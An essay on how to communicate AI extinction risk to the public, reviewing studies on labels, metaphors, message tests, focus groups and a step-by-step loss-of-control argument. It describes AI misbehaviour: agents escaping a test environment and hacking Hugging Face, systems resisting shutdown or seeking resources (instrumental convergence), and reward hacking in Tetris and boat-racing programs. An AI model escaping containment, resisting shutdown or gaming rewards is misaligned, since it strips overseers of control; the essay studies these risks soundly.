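Both sides were mostly choosing which claim to make, although they talked about branding. Longtermism is a moral view, and someone who cares little about the distant future can still fear existential risk for the sake of people alive today. A researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, made a related point in a discussion of *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*. The organisation had renamed one of its causes from "creating a better future"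 to "reducing global catastrophic risks". The researcher denied that this was public relations and explained that donors with different values could support the same work.

### What people thought of the names

Rethink Priorities later tested these names in three pilot studies. The most useful one measured reactions to the names separately from reactions to the ideas. About 2,100 American adults rated how much they liked each movement or field on a list. Of these, 690 were randomly assigned to see only the names, 696 only descriptions, and 710 both.

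"Longtermism" did badly in all three groups. It did badly even with people who read only the description, without the word, so another name is unlikely to make the idea popular. The description may have put people off, though, because it was abstract and said the benefits were "hundreds or thousands of years away". People liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" fairly well in every form, and its description listed concrete threats such as pandemics and nuclear war.

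Most of the other names, including "effective altruism", scored clearly lower alone than their descriptions did. The scores were lower because more people answered neutrally, not because more people disliked the names. They probably couldn't tell what the names meant. "Effective giving" did about as well without its description, perhaps because its meaning is clear. Adding a sentence of explanation to an obscure name may therefore help more than looking for a better name.

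In another of the pilots, about 1,200 British adults rated names, shown with descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 7. "AI safety", "pandemic preparedness" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" scored highest. "Effective altruism", "effective giving" and "climate change action" were slightly behind, and "longtermism" was far lower, averaging 4.75 compared with 6.00 for "AI safety". Each person rated every item, so the scores are partly comparisons, and people who met only one of these names might react differently. The study also didn't test another name for the same work on AI, such as "AI security". It shows that Britons like the idea of making AI safe, but they could like it without believing that AI is dangerous.

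In the remaining pilot, about 1,400 Americans read short descriptions of various causes, each making either a moderate or a more controversial claim. For AI, the moderate version was about making sure that advanced AI is safe "through research and regulation", and the controversial one was about threats that "could threaten the extinction of humanity". People generally liked the controversial versions less, but they were as positive about preventing pandemics that "could threaten the destruction of humanity" as about strengthening health systems. So mentioning the end of humanity doesn't always put people off. It may do so only when they find the cause implausible, in which case softer words would hide the disagreement.

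Experts and enthusiasts can't reliably guess such results. Before publishing, Rethink Priorities opened six questions about the results on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, and the bettors got four wrong. They gave a 72% chance that Britons would like "effective giving" more than "AI safety". The differences between labels were often too small for samples of this size to detect, and Rethink Priorities warns against relying on the pilots until larger studies repeat them.

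### Describing AI as if it were a person

Writers often say that AI "thinks", "decides" or "wants". Critics say that such anthropomorphic language makes people overestimate the technology and fear it for the wrong reasons. They often object to "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's confident falsehoods, because it suggests that the program perceives things. Someone who warns about AI might instead suspect that describing an AI as having desires makes it sound like a character in a film, so sceptics stop listening. Both worries assume that the wording changes what readers believe.

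In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues tested that assumption on 815 Americans between January and May of that year. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The articles explained either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or the recommendation systems that choose what people see on sites such as YouTube. The researchers wrote each set in two versions. Where one reads that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other reads that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, so those who remained had read the texts with some care.

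The effect of the wording is the difference between two changes:

effect = (after − before, human-like version) − (after − before, plain version)

Subtracting the second change removes any effect the articles had in both versions. The researchers then calculated a Bayes factor for each outcome, which measures how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it can support the conclusion that there is no meaningful effect.

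There were 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven, weakly favoured an effect on one, and was inconclusive on the rest, including loss of control. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a single reading can't show what years of headlines about thinking machines might do.

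Another group, of 97 people, read the "Doomsday" packet, which contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and lost confidence in safety testing (about 37). Their views on whether AI would replace workers stayed roughly the same. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views changed about loss of control, the outcome closest to existential risk.

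The researchers included this group to check whether one sitting could change anyone's mind, and it probably did. But they had no control group and only compared the readers' answers before and after. For safety testing and loss of control, the questions after the reading also differed from those before it, and everyone got them in the same order. Some of the apparent drop in confidence could come from the new questions. The result for AI's effect on society doesn't have that problem, though people who have just read three warnings may guess what answer the researchers expect.

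Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Their experiment is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the Doomsday articles were more alarming in both content and tone. In practice, writing that an AI "tries" to avoid being switched off is unlikely to make the argument much less persuasive, and replacing the verb is unlikely to win readers over. Accuracy is therefore the better reason to choose one wording over the other.

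### When the name is all that people know

Older experiments found that what a system is called can matter a good deal. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) predates ChatGPT and recruited mostly British participants. In its first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence", with no further information.

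People thought of "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the alternatives, and as harder to control than a computer, a computer program or a robot. The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 14% of the variation in how controllable it seemed. But the term made no significant difference when participants compared the system with a human at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

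In the second experiment, 622 people read a few sentences about an employee called Chris. Some read that a manager assigned or evaluated his work, and the others read that an automated system did, with the system given one of six names. Averaged over the two tasks, people trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence" and thought it fairer. But the best name depended on the task. A "sophisticated statistical model" got the most favourable ratings when it evaluated Chris's performance and the least favourable when it assigned him maintenance work.

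These findings look inconsistent with those of Hou and colleagues, probably because the two teams gave people very different amounts to read. Langer and colleagues' participants read a bare term or a short vignette, so they had to guess at the system from its name, while Hou and colleagues' participants read several pages about how the technology works. A label probably influences people most when they know little else, and less as they learn more. The fading difference between "global warming" and "climate change" fits this explanation. The comparison between the two studies is loose, though, because Hou and colleagues also varied the verbs and descriptions more than the name of the technology.

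If that explanation is right, labels for AI risk will matter most in headlines, petitions and survey questions, where the label may be all that people see, and much less in a long conversation.

### Labels that still need a test

A direct test would vary only the term a warning uses for the AI, for instance "superintelligence", "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most things a person can) or "very powerful AI". Published tests of this kind are hard to find, if any exist, and so are tests comparing "AI safety" with "AI security".

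The closest evidence on wording is a survey in which Americans guessed when various kinds of AI would arrive. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023 the median guess was two years for AGI and five years for "human-level artificial intelligence", excluding people who answered "never". Specialists often use these two terms for much the same thing, so the label might explain the gap. It might equally be that many respondents didn't know the abbreviation and were guessing at its meaning. The median for superintelligence was also five years, although it is supposed to exceed human abilities. These answers suggest that the terms don't yet mean much to the public.

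The term "AI security" is attractive because it brings attackers to mind, and more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. But that association may also change the claim, because a listener could fully support AI security while thinking only of hackers and terrorists.

### Metaphor

A metaphor conveys more than a label because it implies a whole explanation. Saying that AI companies are in a race implies that there is a finishing line, a winner and a reason to hurry, and people who accept the word may accept these ideas without noticing.

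The ozone "hole" is the standard example of a successful metaphor. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2000 that it caught the public's attention where climate change did not, because people could understand it through images they already knew from popular culture. But Ungar also thought that the ozone threat felt immediate and concrete, and a comparison of two cases can't show how much the image contributed. In *International AI Narratives Research* (2024), however, Daniel Stone, who studied the language of AI at Cambridge, credits the "greenhouse" metaphor with finally making global warming understandable in the late 1980s. Ungar's example of an issue without a good metaphor is therefore Stone's example of a powerful one, which illustrates how easy it is to credit a metaphor with a success afterwards.

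Experiments are a better guide. In the best-known one, which Stone retells, about 500 people read about crime in a city. Everyone saw the same statistics, but one group read that crime was a beast preying on the weak, and the other that it was a virus infecting the community. The first group tended more to favour police and prisons, and the second education and social reform. The metaphor seemed to suggest the remedy, since people cage a beast and treat a disease.

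Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, the psychologists behind that work, have defended the effect in later experiments, but others have had trouble reproducing it. Gerard Steen and two colleagues ran four follow-up experiments, adding a version without any metaphor. They found that the metaphor had no effect and that reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever version they read. Metaphors may still affect judgement under some conditions, but evidently not strongly enough for the effect to appear every time.

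There is research on which metaphors people use for AI, but little evidence of what effect they have. Stone analysed a sample of 300,000 words from the EU, the UK and the US, much of it from committee hearings. He found that four families of metaphor dominated: race, journey, war and building. Industry speakers consistently used race metaphors. Civil servants preferred journey metaphors, such as paths, steps and milestones. Advocates and academics used many different metaphors but often chose war metaphors, such as threats, battlegrounds and ticking time bombs.

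Stone thinks that the war metaphor harms the advocates' cause. A war needs an enemy, and advocates don't agree on one. Most people distrust technology executives but don't think them evil enough to fight. By 2024, he thought, people who had grown used to chatbots no longer found AI itself a convincing enemy. So they settle on a foreign power such as China, and then they want their own country's companies to win the race. He adds that a war needs a definition of victory, which advocates rarely supply.

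This hypothesis is interesting, but Stone's method can't confirm it. Counting metaphors shows what people said but not how it affected others. His sample of the public is social media comments on the same proceedings, and the commenters may already have feared China. The claim that AI makes an unconvincing enemy also looks less certain now that a third of Americans worry more about autonomous agents than about human misuse. Stone advertises help with framing to people who work on AI policy, so he has a reason to think framing matters.

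Stone's advice about completeness is useful even if the rest is wrong. He quotes a speaker in the European Parliament who compared AI progress to a stream that surges forward and wears away boundaries, and called for flood defences. The image leaves out who is causing the flood. A listener may conclude that nobody is responsible, or that the companies building AI have no choice. Stone's improved version names governments that fail to repair the dam.

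Before using a metaphor, a speaker can ask what it implies about causes, responsibility and remedies, and whether those implications are true. "Race" fits the competition between AI companies quite well, but it also implies that someone wins. A person who believes that everyone on Earth could lose has a reason to avoid the word, regardless of its effect on public opinion.

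## Starting from harms and incidents people can already see

If renaming the danger achieves little, a communicator can talk about a different one. Theusch already worries about driverless trucks, so a campaigner could start with his job and bring up extinction later or not at all. This is a bigger change than a new label, because the listener hears a different claim.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend starting from harms and incidents people can already see. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously and write that early warnings moved them to act, but they think this makes them unusual.

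### Ranking eighteen messages

A study on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested how 1,063 Americans responded to 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Its aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Their method was maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question displayed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most compelling and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 of these questions, so they saw each message three or four times on average. In the simplest version of the method, a message's score is:

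score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

A message that people pick equally often as best and worst scores zero. Forcing a choice prevents people from giving every message high marks, as they tend to do when they rate messages one at a time.

The message about jobs had the highest average score, and the one about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Respondents were more likely to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. In the detailed results, it was worst or second-worst in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary says it did worst "across all demographics".

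MaxDiff can only rank messages against one another. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores balance out around zero. One theme would come first and another last whether all 18 messages made people eager to sign a petition or none did. The researchers had no control group and did not ask anyone to sign anything, so the test can't show that the jobs messages changed anyone's mind, or that the extinction messages failed to. The ranking is still useful to a campaigner choosing one short message for a leaflet.

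Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say on a theme. One mental health message ("AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore.") did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's result, while the other two averaged zero. A badly chosen extinction message could have had the same effect on its theme. The fieldwork also predates the news about rogue agents in the summer of 2026, so extinction might rank higher now.

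Other researchers asked different questions and found that different concerns ranked highest. In the same month, Travis M. had 403 Americans rate 16 worries one at a time for *What's scaring people about AI?* Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and jobs came fourth. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a randomised trial from March 2026 in which the research group Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on various AI harms. Environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, jobs 58 and extinction 14. These scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act.

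Extinction came last in both the American message test and the British trial, but the best opening message depended on which other themes were tested, and the American test had no environmental theme. Messages about jobs may also do worse when researchers ask about action. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

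### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, but admit they have no direct evidence that any applies to AI. They rely most on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing worldview. On this theory, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention but also provoke them to dismiss it. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such a message.

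*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the standard experiment behind the theory. One group writes about their own death and another about something neutral, such as watching television. After a distraction task, everyone rates an essay that praises or criticises their country. According to the theory, people who have thought about death should favour the patriotic essay more. Treger and colleagues repeatedly failed to reproduce this effect. Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, repeated an older experiment with 128 volunteers and didn't find it either. Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad also failed to reproduce it, according to NHH's *New publication in Meta-Psychology*.

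A small replication can miss a real effect, so reviews of the whole literature are more informative. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) assessed at least 643 studies with several statistical tools, which often gave conflicting results. It concluded that some of the effects are real, but that most of the studies were too small and many individual results may be spurious. It advises anyone repeating the experiments to expect a correlation of about 0.18, which would account for roughly 3% of the variation in people's responses (0.18² ≈ 0.03).

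In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) tested the related idea that the norms people have in mind determine how they react to thoughts of death. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but when the researchers corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, their estimates fell to between −0.36 and 0.15. A critic of such research suggested in *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), on the blog Replication Index, that the review by Chen and colleagues might be the final blow to the theory. The review itself doesn't go that far, but an effect this small and unreliable can't support the claim that much of the public is incapable of hearing about extinction.

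The theory also fits the paper's own results badly. Weapons of mass destruction threaten people's lives too, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality. When focus groups discussed children, the examples that came up repeatedly were two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. If reminders of death put people off, these subjects should have done so too.

The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, so they find it hard to believe that AI could become dangerous within a few years. This bias is well documented and may explain why detailed scenarios of fast progress seem unrealistic. It is less clear why it would make a short message fail, since a short message need not mention growth.

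The third is the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues infer from this that people need a personal stake before they engage with a risk. But 43% of the Americans in the study by Travis M. were more concerned about AI's effect on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. People evidently worry without a personal stake, though having one may still help turn worry into action.

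A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction from AI is unlikely, according to opinion polls mentioned by Trippenbach and colleagues. People who think so have a good reason to find the message uncompelling, whatever they feel about death.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Some people want communicators to start with present harms because they think talk of extinction distracts from them. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that made this complaint. If these critics are right, a campaigner who mentions extinction at all could weaken the concerns he hopes to build on.

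Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with a few lines of text, about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across topics.

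Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks a change that stayed statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
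|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm, scale 1–5 | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| Capability of causing immediate harm, scale 1–5 | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, scale 1–10 | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, scale 1–10 | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised it. The drop of 0.42 in May best fits the distraction theory, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051), and there was no such drop in the larger June experiment. The paper's title is therefore somewhat stronger than its results justify, but these experiments make it unlikely that extinction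 stories regularly distract their readers.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It points out that participants filling in rating scales can worry about every risk at once, while a parliament has limited time. The results still offer some reassurance to campaigners speaking to the public, because someone who hears about extinction won't usually stop caring about jobs.

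### A real incident in place of the executives

A visible harm can be something that happened to someone else and made the news. Trippenbach and colleagues found a hint of this in Google searches for "AI regulation". These stayed close to zero through the extinction statement of 2023 and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park later that year. They rose in August 2025 with the news that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide after using a chatbot. Only the timing links the rise to the news, and a search is a long way from political action, as the researchers accept.

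Better evidence about incidents comes from two rounds of focus groups, reported in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The groups of conservative and liberal men and women met on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see whether they respond well or badly to each passage.

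Engagious, an American research firm, expected a speaker to do best by starting with current worries, using the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then calling for regulation. The first-round script supported its section on catastrophic risks with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

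Between the rounds, more details emerged about a recent incident in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped a sealed-off test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says future risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

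Their surprise may help explain why Quinnipiac's measure of concern barely moved between March and September, since a news story can't change the opinion of people who miss it. The specialists who write about AI risk closely followed the break-in and could easily assume that everyone else had too.

Engagious had no control group and doesn't state how many people took part. It also changed several things between rounds. In the second script, it added the incident, said openly that the subject sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is "dehumanizing", which scored much better. Cutting the executives' warnings could have helped by itself, since most Americans distrust the executives. To separate that effect from the incident's, researchers would need to randomly assign people to four scripts: one with the warnings, one with the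 incident, one with both and one with neither.

The result is still believable, because the incident is new evidence. It bears directly on the claim that AI is not a threat yet, and people can accept it without trusting those who sell AI. But it shows only that agents can escape a test environment and do damage. A listener can accept that and still doubt that such agents could kill everyone, or would ever have reason to.

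### Whether to mention the films first

When a speaker describes an AI that escapes, many listeners will think of a film. The speaker can bring this up first, as Engagious did in its second round. Participants responded by naming *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator*, particular episodes of *Star Trek* and several others. Engagious thinks that acknowledging the resemblance may have given them a familiar reference point, but the same script contained the Hugging Face story, so either could have prompted the comparisons. Mentioning a film also doesn't show that someone believes the warning, because people sometimes say "that's just like *Terminator*" to dismiss an idea.

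Trippenbach and colleagues accept that films help people picture a loss of control, but fear that heroes and killer robots lead people to group AI takeover with "superhero villains". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that popular stories distract the public from what AI can do now. Both groups were giving opinions and did not measure how these stories affect people.

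Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, did measure something close to it. In March 2020 they randomly assigned 1,936 Americans to combinations of text and pictures. Participants read that AI can solve many of the world's problems, that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", both claims or neither. Some saw pictures of Siri and Alexa, some of friendly household robots and some of menacing AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, while others saw no picture. Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (opposed to AI) to 4 (in favour).

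The pictures made no significant difference by themselves, but they had a small effect when combined with matching text. Support for AI was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the warning beside the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read the hopeful text beside Siri and Alexa. People who saw the villains with the warning were slightly more opposed to AI than those who read the warning without a picture, so seeing the villains does not appear to have made people dismiss the warning as fiction.

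Only about 120 people saw each of the 16 combinations, so the difference between any two is uncertain. The researchers also asked whether people supported AI, not whether they believed it could end humanity, and opinions formed before ChatGPT may not tell us much about opinions in 2026. Still, the experiment weakens the argument that any reminder of a film ruins a warning.

On this evidence, a speaker can probably mention the films without doing much harm. It would make sense to do so briefly and then say how the real case differs. In *The Terminator* the machine hates people and has a body, and a picture of a killer robot would encourage listeners to think that the argument depends on those things. The speaker can avoid this by admitting that the Hugging Face break-in sounds like a film and then describing what happened.

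### Whether concern about jobs carries over

Suppose a campaigner whose real aim is to prevent extinction gets Theusch's attention by talking about driverless trucks. This serves that aim only if Theusch then starts to worry about extinction too, or supports rules that would reduce the risk of extinction even if he never worries about it.

The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one concern about AI tends to add to another, which gives some reason to expect worry to spread. It suggests that "an engaged public is a teachable one". For example, a parent who worries about chatbots may learn why companies can't make them reliably safe for children, and then start to see what that means for other uses of AI.

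Both dangers arise because developers can't fully control how the systems they train will behave, so the example is well chosen. Job losses don't have this connection to extinction. An AI that takes a truck driver's job may be working as its owner intended, so the driver learns nothing from it about systems that escape control. Harm to children may therefore be a better starting point than job losses for explaining loss of control, even though jobs scored higher in the American message test.

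There is fairly strong evidence that concern about AI's current harms doesn't automatically extend to catastrophic risks. Many Americans in the Ipsos poll saw a high risk to jobs but not a high risk of extinction. Engagious started with current worries in its first round and still failed to convince conservatives about catastrophic risks. It succeeded only after changing its argument for those risks. Starting with jobs may keep people listening, but it doesn't give them a reason to believe that AI could be catastrophic.

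Hoes and Gilardi's study could help settle the matter, since one of its groups read only about immediate harms. Their published analysis focuses on the opposite question, how extinction headlines affect concern about immediate harms. The data are public, so another researcher could check whether the group that read about immediate harms also became more worried about extinction. Five headlines about bias or misinformation would be a weak test of a long campaign about jobs, but they would give better evidence than a correlation in a poll.

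Support for policies may carry over from present harms to future risks more easily than belief does. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that complaints about different harms can build up into a general "policy demand". Outrage about chatbots and suicide could lead to testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Once a government had these powers, it could also use them against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy became parts of one environmental agenda, though they call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction.

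The LessWrong essay gives the British example of Molly Russell, whose father went public about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had promoted to her before she died. A coroner later found that online content had contributed to her death. The campaign began with children and social media, but the Online Safety Act that followed gave a regulator broad powers, which ministers have continued to extend. The case is encouraging for campaigners, but an essay in favour of the strategy would naturally choose a case where it worked. The essay also says its "least proven" claim is that ordinary safeguards overlap with rules for the most advanced AI.

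The overlap depends heavily on which harm the campaign starts from. People who fear for their jobs might reasonably ask for retraining, better unemployment benefits or a tax on automation, none of which would stop a dangerous system. If one town blocks a data center, the developer may build it in another. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign about children could end with age limits or parental controls, which might calm the public without giving the government wider powers. They also warn that the industry could mobilise against the campaign and call it a moral panic.

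Engagious found that its participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred them to "more regulation" in general. If larger samples confirm these findings, a campaign for such measures doesn't need to persuade anyone that humanity could die out, which is the hardest part of the argument.

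That would not be enough for more drastic proposals. A long halt to AI development would be very costly, and it is hard to see why anyone would accept that cost to prevent scams or protect some jobs. Campaigners who want a halt will eventually have to argue that AI could cause extinction. Support based on protecting jobs could also disappear if the industry convinced people that a halt would eliminate jobs.

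### Whether it is honest

Even if starting with jobs works, a campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about trucks is using Theusch's worry to get his signature for another purpose. Theusch might judge the request differently if he knew that purpose. If he found out later, it would confirm the audience's existing suspicion that people who warn about AI have hidden motives.

The approach can be defended on the grounds that nobody can say everything at once and it is polite to start with what the listener cares about. Someone can sincerely fear both job losses and extinction. Fabrizio Gilardi, quoted by the University of Zurich, said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". A person who signs a petition for independent audits is supporting what the petition says, whatever the organiser hopes the audits will eventually prevent.

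A speaker can also move honestly from present harms to existential risk if the two are really connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that they are, because the harm today's AI does to society and politics could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody ever builds a system that escapes human control. The paper presents this argument as a first step that needs more research. The danger it describes is also different from AI takeover, so a speaker who uses the connection to introduce a story about rogue AI has changed the subject again.

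The order of topics therefore seems to matter less than whether listeners know the campaigner's aim by the time he asks them for something. A campaign about children, for example, might have to choose between a bill that sets age limits on chatbots and one that requires safety tests for the most powerful systems. If the age limits would protect children better but the tests would do more to prevent extinction, a campaigner who tells parents to support the tests for their children's sake, without mentioning the other reason, is misleading them. If he tells them that he also fears extinction, they can decide for themselves. The omission matters much less when the same bill is best for both purposes.

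The Engagious script does well by this standard because it names the catastrophic risks before it asks for regulation. The strategy of Trippenbach and colleagues is harder to judge. They don't recommend hiding the aim, and they published their reasoning. But campaigners could follow their plan and use public anger about chatbots to win rules meant to reduce the risk of extinction, without ever mentioning that risk to the people who are angry.

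They explain that people overestimate how common something is when an example comes easily to mind, then recommend vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be", to make AI a bigger political issue. A campaigner who follows this advice is relying on the audience to make that mistake. He can tell the same story honestly if he also says how often such things happen, or admits that nobody knows.

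## Explaining step by step how the harm would happen

Starting with jobs may get Theusch's attention, but job losses give him no reason to think that AI could escape human control. He needs a mechanistic explanation of how it could, step by step. The FrameWorks Institute distinguishes this kind of explanation from a bare assertion. "AI could kill everyone" is an assertion, and so is "Leading scientists think AI could kill everyone", though the second gives the listener someone to trust.

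### A plain version of the argument

The version below is about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI that is doing harm. It takes about a minute to say aloud.

1. Developers don't write an AI's behaviour line by line. They train it, which means adjusting it over and over until it mostly does what they want.
2. Nobody can yet look inside the finished system and reliably read off what it is aiming at.
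3. Companies are giving these systems tasks to carry out on their own, with access to the internet, to messages and to money.
4. Nearly any task is easier for a system that stays switched on and has more computers, money and access. It may therefore try to keep or gain these things, even though nobody asked it to.
5. As systems become more capable, people find it harder to check what they are doing.
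6. By the time people notice a serious mistake, they may be unable to undo it.

A listener may answer the first step by pointing out that people rely on many things they don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and people trust guide dogs, which are trained rather than programmed. The speaker should agree that training usually produces a useful system, and that developers test it before release. But tests only show how a system behaves in the situations that somebody thought to test, and an AI system that behaves badly could do much more damage than a badly trained dog.

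Two small cases make the second step easier to believe. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, describes a program trained to avoid losing at Tetris that learned to pause the game indefinitely just before it lost. Another program, trained to race boats, drove in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of racing properly. Both did what earned a reward instead of what their developers wanted. A well-informed sceptic will reply that these programs were crude, whereas a modern chatbot has learned from a huge amount of human writing and may be much better at working out what people mean. That does make a good outcome more likely, but it doesn't let anyone confirm, by inspecting the chatbot, that the chatbot has the aims it appears to have.

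Many people, including many specialists, picture AI as a tool. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, most of them academic researchers, and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools "without their own goals or drives". The third step doesn't require an AI to have wishes. Suppose a trucking company tells an AI to keep late deliveries to a minimum, and lets it book drivers, send messages and pay bills. The AI then chooses how to pursue the goal the company gave it. A listener can object that the company needn't give the AI so much control. That is true, and it is also an argument for regulating companies that do.

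The fourth step is probably the least familiar. Specialists call it instrumental convergence, meaning that many different goals give a system reason to pursue the same few sub-goals. Wilson compares these sub-goals to money, which most people want because it helps them get other things. In his example, an AI is asked to design a nuclear power plant. More computing power would help, so the AI might try to persuade someone to provide it. It might also try to stop people from shutting it down, because then the design would be left unfinished.

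A careful listener will notice that a system won't always take an action just because it is useful. Most truck drivers follow the rules on rest, even though they could make more deliveries by ignoring them. Developers can train AI systems to accept correction, and this may work with many of them. The argument therefore supports only the word "may" in the fourth step, not the claim that any advanced AI will fight to survive. Specialists are also divided on this. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control on their own.

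Sceptics of the fifth step often say that such capable systems are far off. Among Field's respondents, 42% agreed that AI better at science than the best human scientists is "too far away to be worth worrying about". But Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, point out that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected. Some of Field's respondents distrusted any argument that extends a line on a graph. One wrote that the same logic, applied to computer chips, would end in transistors smaller than physics allows. A speaker can concede that progress may stall. The fifth step also doesn't require an AI that is better than people at everything. A manager at the trucking company would lose track of the AI if it sent more messages in a day than anyone could read.

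At the last step, many listeners will say that someone can turn the system off. 35% of Field's specialists agreed that people can always do so. Listeners who followed the fourth step can see why the system might try to prevent this. The system could also stay on without resisting. If the trucking company has dismissed its planners and every order now goes through the AI, switching it off stops the trucks, so the manager may put up with a worrying fault for months.

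Wilson often heard a broader objection in conversation, that people have always predicted disaster from new technology and the disaster has not come. He answered that no law of physics or biology guarantees that humans will pull through. He also said that the world reduced the danger from nuclear technology because so many people were worried about it. The second answer is better because it explains why some past warnings did not come true, though it doesn't cover the many fears that were mistaken.

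The six steps end with people unable to correct a harmful system. How much harm follows depends on what the system then does, so a listener can accept all six steps without accepting that humanity will die out. A speaker who moves straight from "we lose control" to "everyone dies" adds a seventh step, the most speculative one, without defending it.

### What each extra step costs

The calculation that gave one listener reason to doubt a six-step argument also applies to a whole audience. If 80% of listeners accept each step, and accepting one step makes a person no more or less likely to accept another, 51% will accept every step of a three-step argument and 26% every step of a six-step one. On these assumptions, a speaker who could make the case in three steps instead of six would persuade almost twice as many listeners.

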